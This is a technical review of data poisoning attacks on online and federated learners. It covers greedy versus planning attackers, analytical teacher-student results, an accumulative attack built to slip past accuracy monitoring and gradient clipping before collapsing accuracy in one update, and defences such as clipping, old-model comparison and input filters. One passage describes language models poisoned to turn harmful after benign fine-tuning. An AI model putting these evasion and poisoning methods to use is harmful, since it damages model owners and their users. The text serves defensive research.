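| | Planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the learner | Current model and a formula for its update | Current model and a working copy to practise on |
| Computing | A new optimisation problem for every example | Long training, then almost none |
| New target | Change the goal cost and plan again | Train a new policy |
| New kind of data | Add the new examples and plan again | No change unless the attacker retrains it |

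Both attackers have some protection against changes in the data, despite the planner's apparent advantage in the last row, because both respond to the learner's actual model. In the simplified clustering model, suppose the honest examples shift so that they fall 3 short of the target on average instead of 2. The old policy then lets the centre settle 0.52 from its target. Its cost is 11.5 per step, 17% more than the 9.9 for a policy retrained on the new data. The cost of doing nothing would be 180.

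A planner with outdated examples would at first make much the same mistake, and would correct it slowly. If it started with 1,000 old examples and collected 300 new ones, only 23% of its examples would be new. It could adapt faster by discarding old examples, but Zhang and colleagues' planner keeps them all.

A neural network may perform worse than this simple model suggests, because its outputs can be erratic for models and examples unlike those it was trained on. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Margiotta and colleagues tested a policy on data whose distribution changed during the attack.

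## When does planning ahead beat a greedy attack?

A greedy attacker looks at most one step ahead, so it needs far less computation than a planner or a learned policy. The two main studies disagree about how much less damage it does. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the greedy attack did barely more damage than no attack, while planning often matched a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the whole data stream in advance. Margiotta and colleagues found that a greedy attacker can do as well as a clairvoyant one. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups define "greedy" differently.

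### Two attackers with the same name

Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker sends the example that minimises the cost of the current step. Against logistic regression, their published paper gives this cost as

$$\|x'_t-x_t\|^2-\lambda\cos(\theta_t,\theta^\dagger),$$

where $x'_t$ is the altered input and the cosine measures how closely the learner's weights point in the target direction. The learner already had the model $\theta_t$ before the altered example arrived, so nothing the attacker sends now can change the second term. The cheapest choice is to leave the example alone. Taken literally, this greedy attack is no attack at all. The plots show it doing slightly better than that, so the experiments may have used the next model in place of $\theta_t$.

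The clustering cost function does use the next model. But a single example barely moves a cluster centre, and the greedy attacker counts the benefit for only one step, although it lasts for many. The penalty for almost any change therefore outweighs the benefit the attacker counts.

Margiotta and colleagues give the next step extra weight. Their greedy attacker chooses the action $a$ that minimises

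$$g_{\text{pert}}(a)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\omega$ stands in for all the later steps that the attacker does not simulate. The attacker can calibrate $\omega$ beforehand by running simulated attacks on past data and keeping the value that gives the lowest total cost.

The simplified version of the clustering test, introduced earlier to explain the planner's behaviour, shows how much this weight matters.

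| Attacker | First change | Final distance of each centre from its target | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 2 | 3,620 |
| Greedy, $\omega=1$ | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3,370 |
| Greedy, $\omega=45$ | 4.4 | 0.36 | 1,270 |
| Greedy, $\omega=67$ | 6.5 | 0.26 | 1,350 |
| Best policy | 3.9 | 0.26 | 1,260 |

With $\omega=1$, the model almost exactly reproduces the cost of 3,372 that Zhang and colleagues measured for their greedy attacker. With $\omega=45$, the greedy attacker comes within 1% of the best policy. With $\omega=67$, the discounted sum of an early change's later benefits, the attacker moves the centres to the right place but makes its early changes too large, because it ignores that its later changes will also help.

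The simplified model leaves out random variation and the learner's uneven response to large changes, so calibration might close less of the gap in the real test. Still, the greedy attacker seems to do poorly in that test mostly because it lacks a calibrated value of $\omega$. Calibration is in effect planning done in advance, with the result stored in $\omega$.

### A learner simple enough to solve

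Margiotta and colleagues analysed the problem in a teacher-student setup, a standard way to study learning with exact calculations. A fixed model, the teacher, supplies the clean label for each random input. The student is the online learner. The attacker has a target model and changes the labels before they reach the student. All three models have the same form and differ only in their weights.

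For an honest label $y$ and a target label $y^*$, the attacker sends

$$\tilde y=(1-a)\,y+a\,y^*.$$

An action of $a=0$ leaves the label unchanged, and $a=1$ replaces it with the target's label. Larger values push the label past the target's. The attacker normally uses one value of $a$ for a whole batch.

The goal cost is half the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the target's. The perturbation cost is $\frac12 C E a^2$, where $E$ is the mean squared difference between the target's labels and the clean ones. Here $C$ is the weight on the perturbation cost, so a low $C$ means a strong attack. (In the section on planning, $C$ stood for the highest possible cost of a step.) The student trains on clean data until it matches the teacher, and then the attack begins.

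The simplest case is a linear student that receives very large batches, because chance differences between batches then average out. If the attacker holds $a$ constant, the student sees labels from a model that lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the teacher to the target, and it settles there. Let $p$ be the fraction of the way that the student has moved. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker's long-run cost per step is

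$$C a^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{with } p=a.$$

This is lowest at

$$p=a=\frac{1}{C+1},$$

which is the first of five analytical results. At $C=1$, the student ends up exactly halfway between the teacher and the target.

In the same case, the greedy attacker reaches the same steady state as the best policy when $\omega=d/\eta$, where $d$ is the number of input features and $\eta$ is the step size. This value works because each update closes a fraction $\eta/d$ of the gap between the student and the model that generates its labels. Any displacement therefore fades at that rate, and its benefits over all later steps add up to about $d/\eta$ times the benefit at the next step.

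One simulation used 10 features and a step size of 0.2, so $\omega$ was 50. Without this extra weight, the formula puts the student only 2% of the way to the target at $C=1$, instead of 50%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own greedy attacker.

### Why accuracy collapses all at once

In the second result, the attacker wants to flip the sign of every prediction, which would make every answer wrong in a two-class task. The target's weights are the teacher's weights multiplied by $-1$, so the student's weights settle at $(1-2p)$ times the teacher's.

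At $C=1.1$, the student has moved 48% of the way. Its weights are about 5% of their original size but still have the right signs, so it classifies every input as the teacher would. At $C=0.9$, it has moved 53% of the way and its weights have the wrong signs, so it misclassifies every input. The weights change smoothly as $C$ falls, but accuracy drops from 100% to 0% at $C=1$.

Accuracy is therefore a poor warning sign in this model. The size of the student's predictions would be a better one, because it shrinks by 95% before the first error appears.

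The collapse is less abrupt with small batches because the student's weights keep fluctuating around their average. Near the threshold, these fluctuations move the student back and forth across the midpoint. In simulations, the average accuracy followed a smooth curve that became steeper as the batches grew.

### Why small batches help the attacker

With smaller batches, a greedy attacker can do more damage at the same price. For normally distributed inputs and batches of $B$ examples, the third result is

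$$p=\frac{1}{1+\frac{B}{B+2}\,C}.$$

The table shows what this implies at $C=1$. Its last column gives the price at which the student's average weights pass the midpoint.

| Batch size | Fraction of the way to the target | Average action | Price at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The student moves further even though the average action is smaller. This is possible because the target and the teacher disagree more on some inputs than on others. An action of 0.5 changes the label a lot when the disagreement is large and hardly at all when it is small, but the penalty for the attacker is the same. With one example at a time, the attacker can act strongly on the inputs where an action has the most effect and weakly on the rest. In a large batch, it has to apply the same action to every example.

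The size of the advantage depends on the distribution of the inputs. The greedy action grows with the square of the disagreement, and its effect on the student depends on the action times that square, so the effect depends on the fourth power of the disagreement. For a normal distribution, the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square. A single-example attack with penalty $C$ therefore moves the student as far as a large-batch attack with penalty $C/3$.

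If the attacker can choose a separate action for every label, the batch size stops mattering. The fourth result gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+C/3}$$

for every batch size, the same as for single examples. The attacker has more numbers to compute, but large batches no longer protect the student.

However, the batch-size effect depends on how the study penalizes the attacker's actions. If the penalty were the squared change in each label instead of $a^2$, exploiting large disagreements would carry a larger penalty, and the same calculation would give $p=1/(C+1)$ for every batch size. Whether small batches are more dangerous therefore depends on what limits the attacker. If a filter flags labels that are far from their expected values, the second penalty is more realistic.

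### Controlling only part of each batch

The fifth result is about an attacker who can change only some of the labels in each batch. Let $q$ be the fraction it controls. With very large batches, the honest labels pull the student back towards the teacher, so it settles at $p=qa$. If the price of an action stays the same, minimising the attacker's cost gives

$$a=\frac{q}{C+q^2},\qquad p=\frac{q^2}{C+q^2}.$$

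Losing control of half the labels costs the attacker more than half of its effect. At $C=1$ and $q=0.5$, the student moves 20% of the way instead of 50%, because each action now achieves less and the attacker has less reason to pay for it. With batches of 10, it moves about 26% of the way. To reach the midpoint with half of each large batch, the attacker needs a price of 0.25 instead of 1. (If the price fell in proportion to the number of labels changed, the student would move 33% of the way.)

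These formulas allow the attacker to use labels beyond the target's, where $a$ exceeds 1. If the learner rejects such labels, the student can move at most a fraction $q$ of the way to the target. An attacker who controls less than half of each large batch would then never reach the midpoint, however lightly its actions were penalized. Margiotta and colleagues allowed actions between $-2$ and 3 in their simulations. With a maximum of 3, controlling just over one sixth of the labels is enough to reach the midpoint.

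### Greedy and clairvoyant attacks compared

The formulas cover long-run averages, so Margiotta and colleagues also compared attackers on the same simulated streams. The clairvoyant attacker saw the full stream in advance and chose all its actions with a numerical solver. Against the linear student, the calibrated greedy attacker performed almost as well, and the weight $d/\eta$ was close to optimal even for batches of 1 and 10. Greedy attacks also performed almost as well as clairvoyant ones against more complex students.

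The clairvoyant attacker gained little from its extra knowledge in these tests. Successive inputs were independent, so the stream had no pattern to exploit. The attack continued indefinitely with a constant penalty, so no moment was better for attacking than any other. Because the attacker changed labels rather than inputs, the linear student's next weights were a linear function of the action.

The first experiments on real images used logistic regression on the 1s and 7s of MNIST. The learner trained on honest labels until it stopped improving, and then the attacker started flipping labels. As in the linear theory, accuracy stayed high for weak attacks and fell sharply beyond a critical strength. Accuracy fell when the learner's predictions were about as far from the honest ones as from the attacker's.

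Margiotta and colleagues also ran experiments with larger models and with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The models were LeNet, an early convolutional network, and the deeper VGG11 and ResNet18. They again found the main features of the theory, including the greedy attack's greater efficiency when data arrive in small batches.

The agreement is qualitative. A deep network's weights do not all respond at the rate $\eta/d$, so the exact value $d/\eta$ need not be right for it, and the attacker has to calibrate $\omega$ by simulation. Pixels also do not follow a normal distribution, so the factor of 3 for single examples need not hold. These tests support a threshold and a batch-size effect in networks used in practice, but the figures of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.75 apply only to the linear student.

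### How far the results reach

The theory's formulas assume that the long-run steady state dominates the attacker's total cost, but the experiments discounted that cost by a factor of 0.995 per step. With the simulation's 10 features and step size of 0.2, a planner who applied the discount exactly would let the student settle 44% of the way to the target at $C=1$, instead of the 50% the theory predicts. The theory would be less accurate for a stream that ends soon after the attack begins.

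A steady state also requires the attack to continue, since honest data would otherwise bring the student back to the teacher. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies rarer attacks on a learner that faces a series of tasks and checks them against one another. It proves that this learner still converges as long as the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks.

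Margiotta and colleagues' student accepts every label it receives. A defence could change the ranking of the attackers, for example by rejecting the large early changes that a greedy attacker with a high $\omega$ tends to make. There is little evidence from defended learners. Bose and colleagues tuned a learner's step size and regulariser to resist poisoning, then attacked it with flipped labels and with inputs fitted to the current model by one or more gradient steps. These attacks did less harm than the proved limit allows, but none of them planned ahead, so an attacker that did might come closer to the limit.

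The two main studies are also hard to compare directly, because one attacker changes inputs and the other changes labels. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) suggests that this difference grows with the size of the model. If honest gradients point in random directions among $D$ parameters, each one carries little information about the direction in which the model should move. Flipping a label can only reverse an honest gradient, whereas a crafted input can concentrate its whole effect in a single direction. The paper therefore estimates that label flipping is $\sqrt D$ times less harmful, which is a factor of 28 for a linear classifier with one weight for each of MNIST's 784 pixels. So even a nearly optimal greedy attack on labels may be much weaker than a good attack on inputs.

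### When a long horizon pays

Even a well-calibrated greedy attack can fail if the quickest way towards the target leads to a place where the learner hardly moves. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, found this in a simpler problem, where a teacher chooses every example to bring a learner to a target model in as few steps as possible. The learner used least squares with a step size of 0.01, and the teacher could choose inputs of length at most 1 and labels between $-1$ and 1.

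Their greedy teacher does take the next model into account, since it picks the example that brings that model closest to the target. Their setup also has no perturbation cost to balance against progress, so changing $\omega$ would have no effect. They compared the greedy teacher with a planner and with a teacher that always moves the model in a straight line towards the target.

| Starting and target weights | Steps when greedy | Steps in a straight line | Steps with planning | Greedy steps per planned step |
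|---|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 1) to (2, 0) | 233 | 161 | 148 | 1.6 |
| From (0, 2) to (4, 0) | 721 | 330 | 221 | 3.3 |
| From (0, 4) to (8, 0) | 2,667 | 867 | 292 | 9.1 |
| From (0, 8) to (16, 0) | 10,581 | 2,849 | 346 | 31 |

The learner's update is $\eta(y-\theta\cdot x)x$, which is not linear in the input. Suppose its weights are (8, 0) and the target is (16, 0). An input $(c,0)$ with the label 1 moves the first weight by $0.01(1-8c)c$. Increasing $c$ makes the step larger at first, but it also raises the prediction. Once $c$ exceeds 1/8, the prediction is above the label and the learner moves away from the target. The best choice is $c=1/16$, which moves the weight by only 0.0003. An input of $(0,1)$ with the same label would move the learner sideways by 0.01, 32 times as far.

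The greedy teacher makes fast progress until it reaches the line through the origin and the target, then has to move slowly along it. The planner avoids this slow direction by taking a route that looks indirect. Zhang and colleagues' attacker also changes inputs, so it may face the same problem with logistic regression, whose update is also nonlinear in the input. Comparing it with a greedy attacker that puts a calibrated weight on the next model would show how much of the gap in their logistic tests comes from this problem, but neither they nor Margiotta and colleagues ran that comparison.

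Planning also helps when the attacker cares about the model at a particular moment. For example, with the linear student, very large batches, $\eta/d=0.02$ and a stream of 400 batches, an attacker might only need the final model to be halfway to the target. Holding $a=0.5$ throughout would achieve this, with squared actions summing to 100. The plan that minimizes this sum does almost nothing at first and raises $a$ steadily to about 1 at the end, for a total of 25. A constant $\omega$ can't produce that schedule, because the value of changing the model now depends on how many batches are left.

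A limit on the number of changes has a similar effect. If the attacker can use only $K$ examples, each one used now leaves one fewer for later, so the attacker has to judge whether a better opportunity is coming. If each change instead carries its own penalty, using one now does not prevent the attacker from using another later. Changes can also interact. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) gives an example on a fixed dataset in which adding the best single point and then the best second point does less damage than choosing the two together.

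Predictable changes in the stream would also favour a planner. If a company sends its newsletter every Monday, a spammer who wants the filter to block it could prepare by poisoning the filter on Sunday. A stream of independent examples has no such changes to prepare for.

A calibrated greedy attacker loses little by looking only one step ahead when the attack continues indefinitely on independent data, each change is penalized, and the learner responds almost linearly. It loses most when early changes only prepare for a later one, as in Pang and colleagues' attack, which prepares the model for a single damaging batch.

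## Can harm be built up unnoticed and released in one update?

A service that learns from live data can monitor its model's accuracy and stop training if accuracy falls. This check takes little computation and works against an attacker who lowers accuracy a little with each batch. Pang and colleagues designed an attack that evades the check. During a preparation phase, the poisoned batches leave accuracy roughly unchanged but make the model very sensitive to one later batch, the trigger. When the learner trains on the trigger, which can consist entirely of unpoisoned data, accuracy collapses in a single update, before anyone can intervene.

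### Why two gradients decide the size of the drop

Let $L_V$ be the loss on a separate validation set and $L_B$ the loss on the trigger batch. The learner moves its model by $-\eta\nabla L_B(\theta_T)$. If the step is small, the validation loss afterwards is approximately

$$L_V(\theta_{T+1})\approx L_V(\theta_T)-\eta\,\nabla L_V(\theta_T)\cdot\nabla L_B(\theta_T).$$

The dot product equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. On a normally trained model, clean training data and validation data push the weights in similar directions, so the product is positive and the update lowers the validation loss. The attacker wants a large negative product. An attacker who alters only the trigger batch can change only one of the gradients, but both also depend on the model $\theta_T$, which earlier batches have shaped.

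A network with two weights shows how much the model matters. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The correct output for an input of 1 is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.01. The trigger is one example with the false label 0.

| Weights $a$ and $b$ | Output before | Dot product | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.949 and 0.949 | 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| 9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | −7.3 | 0.17 |

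The two models give the same output for every input, so checking accuracy cannot distinguish them. In both models, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but they are 6.7 times as long in the second. The approximation predicts that the second model's validation loss will rise by 0.07, but it actually rises by 0.34. The approximation therefore shows the attacker which way to push the model, but it can badly underestimate the damage.

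During the preparation, the attacker alters each batch so that its gradient points as closely as possible along

$$\nabla L_t(\theta_t)+\lambda\,\nabla\big(\nabla L_V(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L_B(\theta_t)\big),$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the clean version of the batch. The first term keeps accuracy up. The second makes the dot product more negative with each update. The attacker can't compute the final model in advance, so it uses the current one instead.

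This attacker looks no further ahead than a greedy one, but it can still prepare for the trigger because its goal cost rewards sensitivity. The planners described earlier instead make heavy early changes that move the model openly towards a target. The sensitivity-based attacker needs to know the trigger batch in advance, as well as the learner's weights.

### How this differs from a backdoor

Pang and colleagues' attack acts during training, requires no control over later inputs, and damages predictions on ordinary data, whereas a backdoor causes harm only when someone uses the model on particular inputs.

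A backdoor can be delayed without being this kind of attack. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the compromised model behaves normally until enough trigger patterns have appeared in its inputs. The harm still depends on how people use the model, not on a training update.

### Results when the attacker changes gradients

The attack did the most damage in simulated federated learning, where the attacker can change the gradients directly. Pang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes, or 20,000 updates. After the attacker had prepared the model over 1,000 updates, its accuracy was 82.09%. A single update on a clean batch then cut accuracy to 27.66%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

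The sensitivity took time to build. In a related test, accuracy after an honest trigger was 84% following 50 preparatory updates, 63% following 200 and 42% following 500. With a poisoned trigger, accuracy fell to 34% following 200 preparatory updates.

In the main test, the server clipped gradients to a maximum length. The next table shows how the result depends on that maximum. For the attack without preparation, the table gives the result from the most damaging of four settings.

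| Maximum gradient length | Accuracy after one poisoned update, no preparation | Accuracy after preparation and an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Preparation helps the attacker get past clipping, which would stop a direct attack. Without clipping, the attacker doesn't need to prepare, because one huge gradient ruins the model immediately.

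The attacker needed only one client in every hundred. That client sends the total gradient the attacker wants minus the sum of the honest gradients, so the honest contributions cancel out. The attacker must therefore know what the other clients will send, and Pang and colleagues assume full white-box access, including the random seeds.

The trick also relies on the server clipping only *after* adding up the gradients. *FedGraM* (2025) describes a stricter version, which it says is widely used, where the server clips each client's update before averaging, so a single client can't outweigh all the others. Pang and colleagues show that $M$ malicious clients can then contribute at most $M$ times the clipping limit, but their own results with clipping are for a server that clips the summed gradients.

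Because the clean training is long, the poison makes up less than 5% of all the data, even if every item in the preparation is counted as poisoned.

### Results when the attacker changes images

The attack was much weaker when Pang and colleagues simulated ordinary online learning and let the attacker change only images. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and no pixel could change by more than a limit that ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The attacker stopped preparing if accuracy, which started at 83.4%, fell below about 80%.

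The trigger then lowered accuracy by roughly 3 to 12 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.9 points for a poisoned batch with no preparation. When the attacker altered only 10% of the images in each batch, the best version of the attack still lowered accuracy by 6.2 points.

The largest drop was 12.4 points, when the attacker altered 60% of the images in each batch.

In a separate comparison of techniques, with every image altered, the largest drop was 12.0 points, but to get it Pang and colleagues also raised the learner's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 during the preparation. Momentum is the share of each step that carries over into the next, and someone who only supplies images would not control it. At the normal setting, the largest drop was 11.0 points with a poisoned trigger and about 4 with an unpoisoned one.

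Submitting images gives an attacker less control than submitting gradients, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) compared the two directly in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. Both attackers knew the model's weights and computed new poison at every step, and neither tried to hide the damage.

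Accuracy fell to the level of guessing when 1% of the gradients were malicious. Poisoned images can also ruin a neural network, but under narrower conditions. With 1% of the images malicious, training broke down in three out of four runs with plain stochastic gradient descent. The image attack failed to break a learner that used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, and it became weaker when the images had to stay close to real ones.

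### Clipping slows both the attacker and the learner

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) explains that clipping works against ordinary poisoning because the poisoned data tends to produce unusually large gradients. The accumulative attack uses smaller gradients. A clipping limit of 0.1 kept the final accuracy at 81.0%, but Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows learning from clean data.

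All these tests used the same 1,000 updates of preparation, so an attacker who prepared for longer might overcome a tighter limit. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) give some evidence for this in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They found that two earlier attacks often reversed more than a third of the entries in their updates from one round to the next, which cancelled much of the damage. Their own attack pushes the model in one fixed random direction throughout, so small steps add up even after clipping.

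They report that it broke eight defences using fake clients that had no information about the honest clients' data or updates. Unlike Pang and colleagues' attack, it is not designed to keep accuracy steady, so a monitor could notice the decline.

Pang and colleagues also tried four anomaly detectors, which compare the network's internal features for a new image with those of clean images. The accumulative poison looked less unusual than ordinary poison. They reported the detectors' scores but not how many poisoned images each detector would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

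### Comparing the model with its past self

The attacker fits each poisoned image to the current model, so an older copy of the model may respond to it quite differently. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a defence on this idea in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*. The learner keeps an old copy and compares its output with the current model's on every incoming image. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the learner adjusts the image in small steps that make it easier to classify correctly, stopping when the difference falls below the threshold or after a maximum number of steps.

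They tested this against image poisoning on CIFAR-10, where accuracy started at 86.3%. They also tested clipping and adversarial training, which adjusts every image in a similar way without checking it first.

| Defence | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after trigger | Accuracy after 100 clean batches instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
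| Adversarial training | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Comparison with old model | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The comparison reduced the drop at the trigger from 25.3 points to 3.8. But the defended model had already lost 5.1 points during the preparation, so it lost 9 points in total. It finished 2.2 points ahead of clipping and took about 13 times as long per batch. Clipping gave the best result on clean data, probably because it barely moved the model from its good starting point. A longer test would better show how much clipping slows learning.

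Without a defense, the drop is about twice the largest that Pang and colleagues found with images. The attack was also less stealthy, because accuracy fell by more than 10 points before the trigger arrived. Pang and colleagues' limit of 80% would have ended the preparation earlier.

The defence needs careful tuning. On clean CIFAR-10 data, 28% of images exceeded the threshold and were corrected unnecessarily. When Zhu and colleagues used an old copy from pass 30 instead of pass 20, the drop grew to 13.6 points until they adjusted the threshold. The signal also depends on the network. With VGG-11, poisoned images usually produced a smaller difference than clean ones unless the old copy was at least 28 passes behind.

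Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the comparison and tries to keep the difference small. That restriction cut the drop at the trigger from 30.0 points to 5.4. These results are for a learner with no defence, so they show that evading the comparison weakens the attack, but not how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies learners that face a series of tasks. An attacker who sees only the current task can still do lasting damage. After the attack, validation accuracy looked reasonable but test accuracy was much worse. The proposed detector therefore looks for poison in task vectors, the changes that each task makes to the model's weights.

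### Checking an update before accepting it

New tests of Pang and colleagues' attack, or of the 2023 defence, are hard to find. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the attack but adds no experiments. Recent work has instead applied a similar idea to language models. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a model that seems safe but becomes harmful when other people fine-tune it on harmless data. The attacker trains the model to behave well at first but badly after 50 simulated updates.

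One such model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, initially complied with 3% of harmful requests. After 2,000 updates on each of four harmless datasets, it complied with 56–95%, compared with 11–43% for the ordinary model after the same training. The attacker changes the weights before release instead of poisoning a stream. This attacker does not need to know the user's data, whereas Pang and colleagues' attacker has to know the trigger batch.

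*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that simulates each update before applying it and tests the resulting model on harmful requests and harmless versions of them. The defence penalises the update only if it would weaken safe behaviour or make the model refuse the harmless versions. In tests on AI agents, it reduced the rate of harmful actions from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%.

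As a simpler preview, an online learner could compute the next model, measure its accuracy on held-out data, and adopt it only if accuracy stays steady. This would catch a 54-point drop and require one extra evaluation per update. But rejecting the trigger would leave the learner with a model that is still sensitive, and a later batch might cause a similar collapse. To remove the sensitivity, the learner would have to return to a copy saved before the preparation began, and it could not identify that copy from accuracy, which stays steady during the preparation.

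## Which filters on incoming data stop the attack?

A learner can check each example before training on it and discard any that look wrong, which shrinks the attacker's feasible set. Wang and colleagues worked out how well four such filters protect online logistic regression, mainly under the semi-online objective. Their attacker knows the stream and the filter, inserts up to $K$ examples, and wants the learner to finish at a chosen target model $\theta^\dagger$. Some of the filters barely delay this attacker, while others, under the right conditions, make the target unreachable however many examples the attacker inserts.

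### An attack that heads straight for the target

Each update of logistic regression adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to the weights. The simplest attack exploits this directly. At the end of the stream, the attacker sends

$$x_t=\gamma\,(\theta^\dagger-\theta_t),\qquad y_t=+1,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the input. Putting this into the learner's update rule gives

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\dagger=\left(1-\frac{\eta\gamma}{1+\exp(\gamma\,\theta_t\cdot(\theta^\dagger-\theta_t))}\right)(\theta_t-\theta^\dagger).$$

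Each example moves the model straight towards the target by a fraction of the remaining distance. The attacker doesn't need a backward pass or a search.

The first filter rejects any input longer than a limit $R$. If the model starts at a distance $D$ from the target, the attacker can choose $\gamma=R/D$. The first input then has length $R$, and later ones are shorter. When $R$ is small, the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target is roughly

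$$K\approx\frac{2D}{\eta R}\,\ln\frac{D}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1, the attacker wants it at $-1$, $\eta=0.1$, and $R=1$. The weight changes sign after about 24 poisoned examples and comes within 0.02 of the target after about 180. Another 90 bring it within 0.002.

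Halving $R$ roughly doubles these numbers, so a very strict limit would slow the attacker greatly, but it would also reject honest examples and slow the learner. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the length limit a weak defence at any practical setting.

### When no number of examples is enough

In the second defence, a person or a separate program labels the messages, so the attacker can still write them but cannot decide whether they count as spam.

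Each accepted example can be written as a single vector $z=y\,x$, since $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$ have the same effect on the learner. Every update adds a positive multiple of some accepted $z$ to the model. The total change $\theta_T-\theta_0$ is therefore a weighted sum of accepted vectors, and dividing it by the total weight gives their weighted average. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points. So if the filter only accepts vectors from a convex set that contains no positive multiple of $\theta^\dagger-\theta_0$, the attacker can never reach the target $\theta^\dagger$.

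Suppose a spam filter has weights for only two words, "prize" and "meeting". The weights start at $(1,-1)$, and the attacker wants to change them to $(-1,1)$. The labeller marks a message as spam if it contains "prize" more often than "meeting", and as legitimate if it contains "meeting" more often. For a spam message, the first entry of $z$ is then larger than the second. The same is true for a legitimate message because of the sign change. Every accepted message therefore increases the difference between the first weight and the second, which starts at 2. The attacker needs to bring this difference down to $-2$, and can't do so with correctly labelled messages.

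But the attacker can still do harm by sending spam with the features $(1, 0.9)$, which mentions meetings almost as often as prizes. With a step size of 0.1 and no honest mail in between, about 50 such messages give "meeting" a positive weight. The filter then blocks mail that contains only that word, even though every label was correct. The impossibility result shows only that the attacker can't reach a particular target, so a defender would have to check each target that matters.

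### Filters set on clean data

The other two filters compare each example with clean data from its own class. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the class centres, the averages of the clean examples with each label. The centroid filter accepts an example if its distance from the centre of its class is at most a threshold $\tau$:

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le\tau.$$

The Slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres:

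$$|(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)|\le\tau.$$

Both filters also apply the length limit $R$. Their guarantees assume that the defender computes the centres from clean data that the attacker cannot alter.

Wang and colleagues sort each defence into regimes. The directional attack succeeds quickly in the easy regime, while no attack reaches the target in the hard regime.

| Defence | Easy regime | Hard regime |
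|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Always | Never |
| Independent labelling | Every short input in the attack's direction gets the label the attacker needs | The accepted vectors lie in a convex set with no point in the attack's direction |
| Distance to class centre | $\tau$ exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centre | Both centres oppose the attack, and $\tau$ is too small for any accepted example to help it |
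| Slab | The accepted band for either class contains the origin | Neither band contains the origin, and the attack runs against the direction set by the centres |

The origin matters because the directional attack uses shorter and shorter inputs as it approaches the target. If the accepted region contains the origin, it also contains short inputs in every direction.

A simple calculation suggests why the Slab filter can be strict while rejecting fewer honest examples than a centroid filter. Suppose there are 100 features, the two class centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 1, and honest examples have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every feature. A typical honest example then lies about 5 from its centre, because small deviations in 100 features add up. A centroid filter that excludes the origin would have to reject anything more than 1 from the centre, which is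 nearly all honest data. A Slab filter that accepts examples within 1 of the centre, measured along the line between the two centres, also excludes the origin but keeps 95% of honest examples. However, it ignores the other 99 directions, where only the length limit restrains the attacker.

In the intermediate regime between these two, the accepted region contains points in the attack's direction but not the origin, and the outcome depends on the details. Wang and colleagues give an example with one weight, a step size of 1, a starting value of 0.5 and a target of 1. If the attacker can choose any input up to 10, a single example with an input of about 1.63 is enough. If every input must be exactly 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if every input must be exactly 20, at least 551. The model already classifies such large inputs with great confidence, so they barely change the weight.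 With an input of exactly 2.5, the first update overshoots to about 1.06 and later ones move the weight further away, so the attacker can't reach the target exactly but can get within about 0.06 of it.

The first version of the paper also tested attacks that contaminate the data used to compute the centres. To attack the centroid filter, the attacker adds copies of one example that pull a centre towards the origin. If the centre is at distance 1 from the origin and inputs may have length 5, one poisoned example for every five clean ones is enough to move the centre to the origin. In the experiments, this ratio completely broke the centroid filter on three of four datasets. The Slab filter was more robust, and on every dataset at least one threshold still gave high accuracy.

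### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues used four classification tasks: Breast Cancer, a small medical dataset with 9 features; IMDB film reviews, with 100 features; and two image tasks with 784 features each, MNIST 1s versus 7s and Fashion-MNIST bags versus sandals. In the first version's semi-online tests, the attacker added 80 to 200 examples to the end of the stream, equal to 1.25% of the clean stream for the image tasks, 2% for IMDB and 25% for Breast Cancer.

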